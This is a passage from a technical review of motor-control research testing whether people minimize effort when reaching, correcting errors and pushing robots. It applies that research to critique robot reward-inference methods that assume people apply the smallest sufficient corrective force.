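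Huang and colleagues object that Kistemaker and colleagues designed the curved path to minimize work at the hand and did not measure metabolic energy. Since their own participants had pushed harder while using less energy, they argue that the curved path may not have saved the body any energy.

Another possibility is that people reach straight because they want the cursor they are watching to travel straight. Zahed and Berniker tested this with 70 people in three experiments, using 10-centimetre reaches in a curl field as strong as the one in the metabolic study. Half of the participants saw the cursor throughout. The rest either lost sight of it during the reach or saw neither the cursor nor the target and had to feel for a virtual dimple that the robot created with small forces. The experimenters told participants to stop the hand in the target within the right time, but not what path to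 take.

In all three experiments, the minimum-jerk path described the average reach better than the minimum-torque-change path, which represented an efficient reach. Removing vision made little difference. In the third experiment, where participants practised with a single target, the average combined different responses to the force. Some participants curved their reaches into it and others yielded to it.

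How much this counts against minimal effort depends on whether the efficient path was the right one to compare people's movements with. Muramatsu and colleagues recalculated minimum-torque-change paths for different arms and found them very sensitive to the forearm's properties. Doubling its mass changed the area between the path and a straight line by 61% on average, and halving its moment of inertia (its resistance to being turned) changed the area by 76%. The original model's roughly straight paths depended on a particular set of arm measurements, and more realistic measurements gave curved paths. This is a problem for the minimum-torque-change theory because people's arms differ a good deal while their reaches look alike. It also limits the 2018 study's comparison to rejecting one estimate of the least-effort path, leaving open whether people minimize some other kind of effort.

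The type of force matters too. Zahed and Berniker point out that people do curve their reaches efficiently when the handle behaves like a mass or a spring, and speculate that these loads are more familiar than a curl field. A robot under impedance control behaves much like a spring with damping, so experiments with springs may be a better guide than experiments with curl fields to how people push such a robot.

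The results from the two curl-field studies are compatible. Participants in the metabolic study also ended with nearly straight reaches, and they used less energy as they got better at keeping to them. People can reduce the effort a familiar path takes without looking for the path that takes the least. Bobu and colleagues' comparison with the smallest push, u*, relies on people finding the option that takes the least effort. Using less energy with practice is much weaker evidence for this than choosing a new path to save effort would be.

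### Costs that can fit almost anything

People might also trade several costs against each other. A composite cost adds them together with a weight on each:

C = w₁ × jerk + w₂ × energy + …

Researchers can estimate the weights from recorded movements by inverse optimal control, the same kind of calculation as reward inference in robotics. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) used this method in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* because most previously proposed costs agreed with the data, so they could not tell from that agreement which one the brain uses.

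Adding terms to a cost function does not always improve its predictions much. In *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* (2016), a composite cost function predicted the path of the hand with an average error of 5.5 centimetres, which was not significantly better than the 6.2 centimetres for a function based only on the arm's motion. The error was 11.4 centimetres for a function based on forces and 15.5 centimetres for one based on energy.

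The predictions of a composite cost can also depend on how its terms are weighted. *Direction-dependent arm kinematics reveal optimal integration of gravity cues* (2016) describes a cost that combines jerk with muscular work. This cost predicts that people will move differently with gravity than against it, because gravity can do some of the work. Increasing the weight on jerk makes this difference disappear. If the weight can vary freely, the same formula could fit both people who take advantage of gravity and people who don't.

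If the cost can be anything, the claim that people minimize a cost rules out no movement. Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013) note in *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs* that every movement minimizes at least one cost, that of deviating from the movement itself.

Simulations of human movement often include something close to this. Denayer, Alfio and colleagues (2025), in *A PRISMA systematic review through time on predictive musculoskeletal simulations*, reviewed 114 papers that use model muscles to predict leg movements, mostly walking. Of the papers that used optimization, 73% included reducing effort or energy as a goal, and they say that papers typically assume people move in a way that does this. But 36% also included a term that keeps the simulation close to recorded data. A lifelike result from such a simulation is weak evidence that people minimize effort.

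These papers also differ in which measure of effort they minimize. The most common choice was muscle activation raised to a power, followed by metabolic energy use. In one comparison that the review describes, penalizing the total volume of active muscle led to straighter legs and harder impacts with the ground than penalizing the most active muscles to limit fatigue. The assumption that people minimize effort has better support in walking than in reaching. Huang and colleagues list many experiments in which people chose the speed, step length and step width that used the least metabolic energy.

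A cost function with adjustable weights becomes a testable hypothesis if researchers fit the weights in one task and keep them fixed when predicting another. Wong and colleagues fitted a cost function to arm swinging and used it to predict reaching. Berniker and colleagues did the same with pushing and pulling, which is closer to correcting a robot.

In their experiment, eight people pushed and pulled a fixed handle to steer a virtual 80-kilogram mass up or down as it crossed a screen, and earned points for landing it near a target. The model's cost function included squared force and the squared rate of change of force. Using trials with no hazards, the researchers fitted six weights in the cost function and the size of the random error for each person. They then added a virtual cliff, below which a force of 65 newtons pulled the mass down, and later random disturbances.

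The fitted costs predicted the general pattern, including that people would steer further from the cliff and push harder when there were disturbances. They were much worse at predicting amounts. In each condition, the researchers compared each person with the model fitted to that person on four measures, making 32 comparisons. Person and model differed significantly in 25 comparisons with the cliff alone, 29 with small disturbances and 27 with large ones. Even in the trials used to fit the weights, they differed in 19 of the 32. With small disturbances, people's peak force away from the cliff averaged 26 newtons, but the models predicted 17.

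Berniker and colleagues could not tell whether their participants had needed more practice, whether squared costs were too simple, or whether people's sense of effort changes from one task to another. Any of the three would cause errors in a robot whose designer set λ in one task and used it in another. The robot would predict 17 newtons from someone who pushes with 26, and it would treat the extra 9 as evidence of a stronger preference.

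## Which of their own errors people correct

Planned reaches show how people move when nothing goes wrong. Corrections test the effort assumption differently, because people can either fix an error partway through a movement or leave it. Optimal feedback control makes a definite prediction about which errors they will fix, and experimenters have tested it by disturbing people's arms and misleading their senses.

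### Why it can be best to leave an error alone

People who repeat a movement usually reach the goal but rarely move in the same way twice. Todorov and Jordan (2002), in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, explained this with what is now usually called the minimum intervention principle. Fixing a deviation that does not affect the task gains nothing, takes effort, and adds signal-dependent noise, which may affect something that does matter.

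Both drawbacks enter the mathematics in the same place. Let g be the slope of the future cost, meaning how much the total cost still to come changes with a small change in the body's position. Todorov and Jordan showed that the best motor command is:

a = −Z⁻¹Bᵀg, where Z = R + N

B describes how commands move the body, R is the weight on effort, and N grows with the noise that a command adds and the harm that noise would do. If a deviation makes no difference to the future cost, g is zero and so is the command. Otherwise the command pushes the body towards a state with a lower future cost, and a larger Z makes that push weaker. Even if people did not mind effort (R = 0), it could still be best to leave harmless errors alone because of the noise that correcting them would add, which N accounts for.

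Effort-minimizing models therefore predict that movements will vary more in directions that don't affect the task, because noise disturbs a movement in every direction but people correct only the errors that matter. In one of Todorov and Jordan's simulations, two points started 20 centimetres apart and had to stop at the same place, wherever that was. They always stopped close together, but the meeting place varied a good deal between runs.

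People's movements have a similar pattern. In *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002), Todorov and Jordan reanalysed an experiment in which eight people either moved a hand through six targets or traced a smooth curve. The scatter in hand position varied more along the path when people only had targets to hit (an index of 2.10, against 1.43 for the curves), because they let the hand wander between targets.

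Todorov and Jordan chose the effort penalty in these simulations rather than measuring it in people. They picked a weight small enough to avoid unrealistic undershooting but large enough to have some effect, and made it 100 times smaller for a simulated arm that needed larger commands. Scatter is also weak evidence of selective correction, so experimenters have to cause errors to find out which ones people correct. *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* (2020) reproduces the same pattern of scatter with a model that uses no sensory feedback and so corrects nothing. The model sets the tension in opposing muscles in advance, which makes the arm stiff in the direction that matters.

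### One cursor or two

Diedrichsen (2007), in *Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation*, did this by changing whether an error in one hand was also a problem for the other. Ten right-handed people held a robotic handle in each hand and made 10-centimetre reaches upwards and away from the body. In one session, each hand moved its own cursor to its own target. In the other, both hands moved one cursor, placed at the average of their positions, to one target. On half of the trials, the robot pushed one hand to the left or right as it rose, with a force of about 1 newton when the hand was moving at 30 centimetres per second.

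With two cursors, the model's cost at each moment is:

w_p(‖p_L − q_L‖² + ‖p_R − q_R‖²) + w_v(v_L² + v_R²) + w_a(a_L² + a_R²)

Here p is the position of the left or right hand, q is its target, v is its speed and a is its motor command. The weights on position and speed rise steeply towards the end of the movement, when the hands should be on target and still. With one cursor, the position term becomes:

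w_p‖(p_L + p_R)/2 − q‖²

Everything else stays the same.

Suppose the robot has pushed one hand 2 centimetres to the right, so the shared cursor is 1 centimetre off. That hand could move back 2 centimetres, or both hands could move 1 centimetre to the left. If commands are proportional to distance, their squares add up to 4 when one hand makes the whole correction and 2 when both share it, so sharing takes less effort. Afterwards one hand is still 1 centimetre too far right and the other is 1 centimetre too far left, but these errors cancel in the cursor, so the policy leaves them uncorrected. With a separate cursor for each hand, moving the undisturbed hand would only create a new error.

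Diedrichsen fitted the model's cost weights to undisturbed movements and its arm stiffness to the disturbed hand's movements in the two-cursor session, then used the same values to predict behavior in the one-cursor session. Participants behaved much as the model predicted.

| Measure | Two cursors | One cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Response of the undisturbed hand | No significant change | Corrections from 190 ms after the movement began |
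| Correlation between the hands' endpoints on undisturbed trials, cursor visible | −0.22 | −0.81 |
| The same correlation, cursor hidden | −0.18 | −0.44 |

The principle predicts these negative correlations. When the left hand landed too far to the right, the right hand tended to land too far to the left, which kept the shared cursor on target. Both hands also corrected when the cursor was invisible during the reach, so people weren't just reacting to seeing it go off course. On those trials, the sessions differed only in what people thought they were controlling.

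Uncertainty about the target can't explain this result, because the targets were equally clear in both sessions. The sharing implies some penalty on large commands, since otherwise it wouldn't matter which hand moved. That penalty could be on effort, on noise, or on both, because if each hand's noise is proportional to its command, sharing the correction also halves the variance it adds to the cursor's position.

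### A wide target and a false sense of position

In *Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching*, Keyser, Ramakers and colleagues (2018) created errors without moving the arm. Vibrating a muscle makes the nervous system register it as longer than it is, so vibrating the biceps produces a response as if the elbow had straightened too far. Nine people reached 20 centimetres to a target that was either 1 centimetre or more than 30 centimetres wide. On vibration trials, a robotic handle kept the hand on a straight track between stiff virtual walls, and the experimenters measured each correction as the force of the hand against a wall.

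| Vibrated muscle and reach | Correction, narrow target | Correction, wide target |
|---|---|---|
| Biceps, reaching away from the body | 3.6 N | 2.3 N |
| Triceps, reaching towards the body | 2.4 N | 1.5 N |

Target width began to affect the force about 100 milliseconds after the vibration started, which is probably too soon for a deliberate decision. Earlier experiments that disturbed vision or the sense of balance had found similar reductions, of 40% and 33%.

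People therefore corrected less when sideways error stopped mattering, but they still used nearly two thirds of the force. Keyser and colleagues discuss two possible reasons. Part of the response may be a fast reflex that does not depend on the task. Or people may have corrected early because they had to cancel any sideways motion to stop at the target, and cancelling it early takes smaller commands. Asking people to swing through the target instead of stopping could separate these explanations, since a reflex would stay the same and a response that prepares for the stop would shrink. If much of the response is reflex, then some of the force in a correction is not evidence of what the person wants.

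Both targets were clearly visible, so uncertainty about the target does not explain the difference here either. Noise is a weaker alternative to the effort explanation than it was with two hands. If a sideways correction adds only sideways noise, that noise is as harmless as the original error, so noise is a reason not to correct only if it also affects the length of the reach. Effort is a reason not to correct in either case. Another possible explanation, which Keyser and colleagues could not rule out, is that people tensed their muscles more for the narrow target, since tense muscles respond more strongly to vibration.

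### Stopping short with time to spare

Uncertainty about a target's location affects how much people correct their errors. In *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction* (Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert, 2017), 16 people tried to place a fingertip at the point where a dumbbell on a screen would balance. When the dumbbell's two disks were equal, this was the midpoint. When the disks were unequal, people had to judge where the point was, and their answers varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.02 centimetres instead of 0.40. A cursor showed the finger's position but disappeared during the reach. On some trials it reappeared about 0.5 or 1.5 centimetres to one side of the finger, which participants did not notice. They had three seconds to adjust, and on average they stopped after 1.6 seconds.

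People corrected about 97% of the shift with equal disks and about 84% with unequal disks, which would leave 2.4 millimetres of a 1.5-centimetre shift uncorrected. This remaining error had no measurable effect on their scores. Acerbi and colleagues calculated that correcting only 84% with equal disks would have lowered people's average score of 7.4 by about one point.

Uncertainty about the target cannot produce this result by itself. People who are unsure of the balance point still have a best guess, and they should move all the way to it if moving carries no penalty. Acerbi and colleagues' model therefore includes a penalty for adjusting that grows with the distance moved, and uncertainty determines whether moving the last few millimetres is worth that penalty.

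Whether a model reproduces the result also depends on how the penalty grows with the size of the miss. With a squared penalty, the expected penalty for stopping at a distance d from the best guess is d² + s², where s is the standard deviation of the uncertainty. Moving closer reduces it by the same amount however large s is, so a model with a squared penalty, like the one in Diedrichsen's cost function, cannot reproduce the result. The score in this experiment followed a bell curve that fell to zero about a centimetre from the balance point. For someone who doesn't know where the curve is centred, a small move makes little difference to the expected score.

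The experiment could not identify what participants might save by adjusting less, such as energy, time or computation. Moving a fingertip another 2 millimetres takes very little energy, so muscular effort seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Acerbi and colleagues also mention explanations that do not involve such savings, for instance that participants mistook the reappearing cursor for new evidence about the target.

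Uncertainty about where one's own hand is can make a partial correction best even when correcting takes no effort. In a 2013 experiment by van Dam and Ernst, which Acerbi and colleagues discuss, people had unlimited time to fix their own pointing errors but hardly did so. This was sensible, given how little they knew about where their finger was. Suppose a blurred glimpse suggests that someone has missed by 2 centimetres, but the glimpse is as unreliable as their pointing. Their best estimate of the error is then 1 centimetre, so they should correct half of what they saw.

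A more direct test for effort is to change how much of it a correction takes. Ronayette, Cignetti and colleagues (2026) did this with speech in *Articulatory effort modulates speech adaptation to auditory perturbations*. French speakers said "nœud" (knot) while software gradually altered the sound of their voice so that the word drifted towards "nez" (nose). They could compensate by rounding their lips more, but to do so they had to squeeze a tube between their lips. Narrowing the tube by 6 millimetres took 0.4 newtons for a flexible tube and 2.25 for a more rigid one. With the rigid tube, people compensated less, and their compensation levelled off at a smaller distortion. This was gradual adaptation over many words, so it may not apply to quick corrections, but it is good evidence that people accept a larger error when fixing it takes more force.

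### Ignoring an error and fixing one cheaply

Optimal feedback control predicts that people leave errors alone when they don't affect the task, and that they use the least force that will fix the errors they do correct. These claims are easy to confuse, but one could be true without the other. For example, someone might ignore a mug's sideways drift and still push it down twice as hard as necessary.

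The evidence that people correct selectively is much better. Experimenters have found selective correction with several kinds of disturbance, and the finding does not depend on getting the effort cost exactly right. But *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables* (2013) found exceptions. People holding an object still in a three-fingered grip sometimes corrected fingertip forces that were irrelevant to the task, and sometimes left relevant ones uncorrected.

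Evidence on whether people use the least force is more mixed. When right-handed people control one cursor with both hands, they correct more with the left hand, according to *Mechanisms of responsibility assignment during redundant reaching movements* (2013). Yet the right hand corrects the same errors faster and more efficiently when it works alone. Miall (2010), in *Motor Control*, describes an experiment by White and Diedrichsen in which one hand first practised a task with large errors, then took on more of the correcting when both hands worked together. People seem to correct more with the hand that is more likely to have caused the error, which isn't necessarily the hand that can fix it with the least effort.

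Steady pressing gives stronger evidence that people try to limit effort. O'Sullivan, Burdet and Diedrichsen (2009), in *Dissociating Variability and Effort as Determinants of Coordination*, had 15 people hold a total force of 4 to 16 newtons with one finger of each hand. Because fingers differ in steadiness and strength, the experimenters could separate effort from noise. Someone who wanted only to reduce noise would have relied heavily on the steadier finger. Participants shared the force more evenly, and in the model that fitted best, noise made up only about 13% of the total penalty and effort made up the rest.

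Kolossiatis, Charalambous and Burdet (2016), in *How Variability and Effort Determine Coordination at Large Forces*, extended the range to 28 newtons and found that the cost function changed with force. At low forces, people mainly kept the absolute forces even. From about 20 newtons, they gave equal weight to each finger's force relative to its own maximum, and noise hardly mattered, so a single λ would not describe both ranges.

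A robot also couldn't detect that these people had reduced their effort. Dividing 10 newtons between two fingers as 5 and 5 instead of 8 and 2 reduces the sum of squared forces from 68 to 50, but a robot would measure 10 newtons either way if both fingers pressed on the same part of it in the same direction. O'Sullivan and colleagues add that squared force doesn't measure energy, since the energy used in steady pressing depends more closely on the sum of the unsquared forces over time.

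Selective correction could be useful to a robot even if people don't minimize force. Someone who always fixes the mug's height but lets it drift sideways probably cares about height, and a robot can infer this without calculating the smallest push, u*. Bobu and colleagues' method does need u*, and selective correction can lead it to wrong estimates. A person who cares only about height has little reason to remove a stray sideways force from their push, and the method would lower β̂ for that push even though the person was trying to correct the height.

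### From one's own arm to a robot's

In most of these experiments, people made fast corrections to their own arm movements. Crevecoeur and Scott (2014), in *Beyond Muscles Stiffness*, measured how fast such corrections can be by jolting people's elbows and asking them to return to a target. Successful returns took about 400 milliseconds with a lenient time limit and 270 with a strict one. They argue that corrections this fast and stable depend on the brain's internal model of the arm. People have had their whole lives to build that model, and they also practised the tasks. For example, Diedrichsen's participants made 576 reaches in each session.

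A person correcting a robot has to watch it, judge whether its path will lead to a bad result, decide whether to step in, and then take hold of a machine whose weight and stiffness they may not know. The claim about least force is the less likely of the two to carry over, because finding the smallest sufficient push requires knowing how far the robot will move under a given force. Even a simple mechanical link can make predictions about effort fail. In *How virtual and mechanical coupling impact bimanual tracking* (2022), changing how much each hand contributed to a shared cursor affected how people divided the effort, but only when the hands were not physically connected.

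To leave unimportant errors alone, people mostly need to know what matters, and they can know this for a robot as well as for their own arm. But they may be unsure of the exact goal. Few people could say how high a robot should carry a mug, and Acerbi and colleagues' results suggest that someone this unsure would stop pushing once the mug was roughly low enough. The final height would then depend on their uncertainty and the effort of pushing further, as well as on the height they prefer. A robot that treated the final height as their exact preference would keep carrying the mug slightly too high.

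## Forces people apply to tools, partners and robots

When people turn a crank, move a table with a friend or hold a robot's hand, they are in contact with something that pushes back, as they are when they make a correction. Experimenters have studied such contact much less than reaching, but it tests more directly whether people use the least force the task requires.

### Guiding a handle around a circle

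In *Controlling Physical Interactions*, Koeppen, Huber and colleagues (2017) tested whether people minimize muscle effort when they guide a handle along a fixed track. Three people moved a robotic handle around a circle with a radius of 10 centimetres. The robot let the handle move freely along the circle but resisted any movement off it with a stiffness of 3,000 newtons per metre. A sling held up the elbow, and participants aimed to complete each turn in about 13 seconds, which was slow enough for the researchers to ignore the forces that speed up and slow down the arm.

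The researchers' model of the arm predicted that people would push towards or away from the centre of the circle if they were saving muscle effort, even though this does not move the handle along. Each muscle pulls the hand in a direction that depends on the arm's posture, usually at an angle to the track. To stop the hand from pressing on the track, a person would have to use other muscles to cancel part of the pull.

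Suppose the handle needs 10 newtons along the track, and the most useful muscle pulls the hand at 30 degrees to the track. That muscle has to pull with 11.5 newtons, which also presses the handle against the track with 5.8 newtons.

| | Let the hand press on the track | Cancel the sideways force |
|---|---|---|
| Force from the first muscle | 11.5 N | 11.5 N |
| Force from a second muscle | 0 N | 5.8 N |
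| Sum of squared muscle forces | 133 | 167 |
| Squared force on the handle | 133 | 100 |

Pressing on the track takes less muscle force, but the robot measures a larger push, so the effort penalty λ‖u_h‖² ranks the two options in the wrong order. If movement along the track were all that mattered, Bobu and colleagues' method would also lower β̂ for the 11.5-newton push, even though this person had used as little muscle effort as possible.

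The model also predicted where muscles should be inactive. At certain points on the circle, a given muscle can pull only towards or away from the centre, so a person saving effort would not use it there. The researchers tested this by recording six muscles with EMG.

| Prediction if people minimize muscle effort | Result |
|---|---|
| They press on the track | They did |
| Each muscle switches off where it cannot help the handle along | Muscles stayed active, and often were not even at their least active |
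| Muscle activity is the same clockwise and anticlockwise | It differed |

The participants pressed on the track, but the muscle recordings show that the model's explanation for this was wrong. Koeppen and colleagues considered whether people had tensed opposing muscles to steady the arm. If so, they expected muscle activity to still dip at the predicted points, but it did not. Errors in the model's arm measurements are also unlikely to explain the mismatch, since using the participants' own limb lengths moved the predicted points by only 1.7 degrees on average.

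The difference between directions is weaker evidence. Any friction left in the handle would oppose the motion and so reverse with its direction, and even someone saving effort would then need different muscles.

Koeppen and colleagues conclude that minimizing muscle effort is not a significant factor in this task, which is a strong conclusion to draw from three people. They also converted the muscle recordings to on or off, so a barely active muscle counted the same as one working hard. The experiment shows that these people did not find the pattern that takes the least effort, but it does not show how much extra effort they used. The researchers acknowledge that more practice might have helped them find it, although circular movements are common in daily life.

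The researchers propose that people save "computational effort" instead. To find the muscle pattern that takes the least effort, the brain would have to know at every moment which way the track runs and what each muscle can contribute. It may be easier to combine a few simple, ready-made actions, which the researchers call dynamic primitives, even if this wastes some force. They did not measure computational effort in this experiment, and without a definition the idea could explain almost any failure to save muscle effort.

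### The path the arm is aiming for

In *Dynamic primitives in constrained action*, Hermus, Doeringer and colleagues (2024) had ten men turn a crank in both directions at three speeds, from 13 seconds to half a second per turn. They pressed against the crank at every speed, in a pattern that depended on its angle.

The researchers modelled the arm much like a robot under impedance control, as a spring with damping that pulls the hand towards a moving target. They could calculate the target's position from the measured force and hand position, using assumed values for the arm's stiffness and damping. For example, if an arm with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre presses steadily outwards with 4 newtons, its target is 2 centimetres outside the circle.

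The targets traced rough ellipses, which tilted differently for clockwise and anticlockwise turns. Hermus and colleagues interpret this as the brain driving the arm with simple back-and-forth oscillations and letting the crank force the hand into a circle. The target has to run ahead of the hand because muscles respond slowly and the arm has mass, which would explain why the tilt depends on direction. On this account, the force on the crank comes from the mismatch between the ellipse and the circle, and the person does not choose it by weighing effort against anything else.

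At the slowest speed, the men could not turn the crank steadily. Their speed varied by 26% to 28% around its average, compared with 11% at the fastest speed. Hermus and colleagues attribute this to people being unable to keep up a smooth cycle that takes longer than about 2 to 5 seconds, so that they make a series of short movements instead. Koeppen and colleagues' participants moved just as slowly, and their speed varied even more.

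The ellipses depend on a simplified model of the arm that uses the same stiffness and damping for every participant. But the difference in tilt remained when the researchers varied both values over a threefold range, so a poor choice of either value probably does not explain it.

If people push robots in the same way, the force depends as much on the stiffness of the arm as on the goal. A push of 20 newtons on the mug could come from a person aiming 10 centimetres below it with a soft arm, or 5 centimetres below it with an arm twice as stiff. The equation θ = 2λd does not account for this difference.

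The arm's springiness may also make it hard to tell what people are minimizing. In *Body Mechanics, Optimality, and Sensory Feedback*, Sharif Razavian, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023) had 11 people move a virtual cup with a ball rolling inside it, to mimic carrying coffee. On some trials, a 20-newton jolt hit the cup partway through the movement. The researchers simulated the task with optimal feedback control, and the simulation reproduced people's movements only when the model arm had stiffness and damping. With these included, the simulated movements no longer depended much on which cost function the simulation minimized.

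This is a problem for reward inference. If two quite different weights on effort lead to nearly the same movement, the movement contains little information about which weight is right.

### Trying not to push at all

People in the two circular-track experiments were not asked to save force. In another series of experiments, people tried to keep their force low while holding a moving robot, but they still pushed it.

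These experiments use people's tendency to slow their hands in tight bends and speed them up on straighter stretches. The hand's speed v roughly follows v = Kr^β, where r is the radius of the bend, K sets the overall pace and β is close to 1/3. (This β is unrelated to the rationality parameter.) On an ellipse 30 centimetres long and 10 wide, the radius is 45 centimetres at the middle of the long sides and 1.7 at the ends, so a hand following the formula moves three times as fast at the middle of the long sides as at the ends.

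In *Velocity-Curvature Patterns Limit Human–Robot Physical Interaction*, Maurice, Huber and colleagues had people hold a robot as it traced an ellipse. Interaction forces were significantly higher when the robot's speed did not follow the human velocity-curvature pattern. These unintended forces fell somewhat with practice, and showing people how hard they were pushing also helped, but the forces never disappeared.

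Edraki, Serré and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Force-velocity coupling limits human adaptation in physical human–robot interaction* with 59 students and three speed profiles, each taking 3 seconds per lap.

| Profile | Exponent β | Speed along the sides compared with the ends |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1/3 | 3 times as fast |
| Constant | 0 | The same |
| Exaggerated | 2/3 | 9 times as fast |

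The experimenters told participants to grip the handle firmly and follow the robot without dragging or pushing it. A sensor in the handle set off a buzzer if the grip became too loose, so participants could not succeed by barely holding on.

In the first experiment, 18 blindfolded participants tried all three profiles. They exerted the least force with the natural profile, though never zero. Reversing the robot's direction made little difference, which suggests that the main limit is how people control their movements rather than the mechanics of particular muscles. With the two unnatural profiles, the forces depended on how much the robot's turning rate differed from the natural one. The pattern of pushes differed between people, but each person tended to repeat their own pattern from lap to lap.

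The second experiment tested whether practice would reduce the forces. Another 41 people each followed one profile for 1,440 laps over three days. Half of the groups saw a cursor that was green when their force was low and red when it was high. Forces fell from the first day to the third for both unnatural profiles in the groups with the cursor, but did not fall significantly for any profile in the groups without it. The groups had only six to eight people each, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

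These participants were told explicitly to minimize force, could feel the force in their hand, and mostly had hours of practice. These conditions are about as favourable to the effort assumption as an experiment can make them, yet people still could not minimize the force without help from a screen. By contrast, people in Huang and colleagues' reaching experiment used less energy with practice even though nobody asked them to. People seem to find it easier to make their own movements more economical than to match a machine's.

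The robot in this experiment was very stiff and took no account of the person, so the forces on a softer arm would probably be smaller. But the problem would remain for a robot that learns from every force it measures. Someone might keep a hand on the arm, ready to step in, while it carries a mug around a bend at constant speed. The robot would measure a regular pattern of pushes and adjust its weights, even though the person was content with the path.

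People also have trouble producing a force of a particular size. In *Dynamic Primitives Limit Human Force Regulation During Motion*, West, Hermus and colleagues (2022) asked people to apply a constant 5 newtons to a moving robot. Participants' errors stopped shrinking with practice and varied with the robot's position. Even a person who knew the smallest sufficient push might therefore be unable to apply it.

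### Two people joined by an elastic band

Better evidence that people keep interaction forces low comes from pairs of people. In *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction* (2026), ten pairs moved their wrists to reach the same targets while connected by a virtual elastic band. Each person wore a wrist exoskeleton that applied the band's pull, and could choose their own speed. They had first done the task alone, so the researchers knew each person's usual pace.

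If both partners had kept to their own pace, the faster one would have stretched the band. The researchers calculated that this would produce about twice the torque they measured with a soft band, and about ten times with a stiff one. The measured torque was also no higher in pairs whose usual speeds were further apart. The partners had evidently adjusted to each other, and they did so within the first few movements.

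This would be expected if people dislike wasting force on each other, but the same pairs did not save effort overall. When the exoskeletons added no resistance, both partners moved faster together than they had alone. For one target, the slower partners sped up by 30% and the faster partners by 20%. Moving the same distance in less time takes more effort.

The study's preferred model explains this by penalizing changes in the torque between partners, as well as effort and time. Each person is unsure how long the other will take, and this uncertainty grows during the movement, so finishing sooner keeps the contact steadier. In this account, people keep the force between them low at least partly to make the interaction predictable. The model was the only one tested that reproduced all the main findings, though a simpler one in which the faster partner leads predicted movement times more accurately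 with the stiff band. The study included only ten pairs, which limited its statistical power, as its reviewers pointed out.

The partners were also trying to reach the same target, so any force between them came from poor timing. A correction starts from a disagreement about where to go, so low force between people who agree is weak evidence of how hard someone will push to overrule a robot, or whether they will use the smallest push that works.

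The contrast with Edraki and colleagues' robot may arise because both people in a pair changed how they moved, whereas the robot kept to its path whatever the person did. A robot arm under plain impedance control is closer to that robot, while one that replans during a correction is a little more like a human partner.

When people in the study worked alone, stable differences between them accounted for 81% of the variation in their speed scores, even though the resistance changed from block to block. The researchers call this trait vigor and describe it as a person's trade-off between time, effort and accuracy. Someone who habitually moves fast would push harder to get the mug down sooner. Because the robot's reward formula has no term for the person's time, the robot would infer that they cared more about the mug's height.

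### Correcting a robot that sorts shapes

Learning methods had long assumed that people trade precision against physical effort when they correct robots. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on actual corrections in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, and knew of no earlier study that had done so. Their participants could step in whenever and however they saw fit, which avoided a weakness of Losey and colleagues' experiment, where participants were told to interact as little as possible.

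Sixty people each supervised a robot arm for 64 trials. In each trial, the arm picked up a coloured shape and started moving it towards a hole, which was supposed to be the same colour as the shape. The experimenters told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. But the robot followed a fixed plan, and everyone received the maximum payment.

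One version of the robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials without help, and the other in only 25%. Half of the planned failures ended at a hole of the wrong colour, and the other half missed the holes altogether. The robot also moved in one of three ways:

- Predictable: it took a short, efficient path to its goal.
- Legible: it exaggerated its direction so that an observer could tell early where it was going.
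- Illegible: it hid its goal by first heading towards places where it did not plan to stop.

Ten people worked with each combination of competence and motion. The arm used admittance control, which measures the person's force and moves the arm to follow it, so the arm yielded easily and did not pull back towards its plan. When the person let go, the arm moved towards the nearest hole.

The researchers measured the effort of a correction by summing the torque at each joint over time and taking the magnitude of the result. They counted only the first correction in each trial. They measured precision by how close the robot's hand was to the correct position and angle at the end of that correction, weighting the two equally.

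This measure of effort differs slightly from the penalty λ‖u_h‖². A torque of 5 newton-metres for two seconds and a torque of 10 newton-metres for one second both add up to 10 over time, so they count as equal effort. If the robot adds up squared torque over time instead, the first comes to 50 and the second to 100. Taken literally, the measure also lets opposite torques cancel, so pushing a joint one way and then equally hard the other way for the same time would count as no effort.

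### A weak link between effort and precision

Wang and colleagues found that corrections that took more effort tended to be more precise, and they present this as evidence for the assumed trade-off. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order of the corrections by effort matches their order by precision, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Motion | Robot that plans to succeed in 25% of trials | Robot that plans to succeed in 75% of trials |
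|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.18 (461 corrections) | 0.05 (175 corrections) |
| Illegible | 0.17 (482 corrections) | 0.02 (153 corrections) |
| Legible | 0.01 (468 corrections) | 0.07 (211 corrections) |

All six correlations are positive but very small. Even at 0.18, a correction's rank in effort accounts for only about 3% of the variation in its rank in precision. At these sample sizes, only the two largest correlations are clearly different from zero.

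The researchers report that with the less competent robot, the correlation was significantly weaker for legible motion than for predictable motion (p = 0.0075). They advise relying less on effort as a sign of precision in that situation. The difference is less certain than it looks because this was the smallest of 11 p-values in their comparison of conditions. It would not be significant if their correction for multiple comparisons were applied to all 11, since the threshold would then be about 0.0045.

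Even a strong correlation would not show that people minimize effort. Suppose three corrections need at least 10, 20 and 30 units of effort to reach their endpoints, and the corrections that need more effort are also more precise.

| Precision of the correction | Smallest sufficient effort | Economical person | Wasteful person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Medium | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| High | 30 | 30 | 90 |

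The correlation is 1 for both people, although one of them uses three times the necessary effort. Conversely, if someone always placed the shape equally well with the least possible effort, their effort would vary only with how far the arm had to go and would not correlate with precision.

Differences in how long corrections last could also produce the correlation without any trade-off. Someone who holds the arm longer applies more total torque and has more time to bring the shape close to the hole, whether or not they are trying to save effort.

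A proper test of minimization would measure how far the push in each correction exceeds the smallest push that could have moved the arm from the same starting point to the same endpoint. For an arm that yields easily, this also requires an assumption about time. If the arm behaves like a freely moving mass, taking twice as long over the same movement cuts the force to a quarter and the total squared force to an eighth. A person who cared only about squared force would therefore move the arm as slowly as possible, which people don't do. The smallest push has no useful definition until the model specifies how long the person is willing to take.

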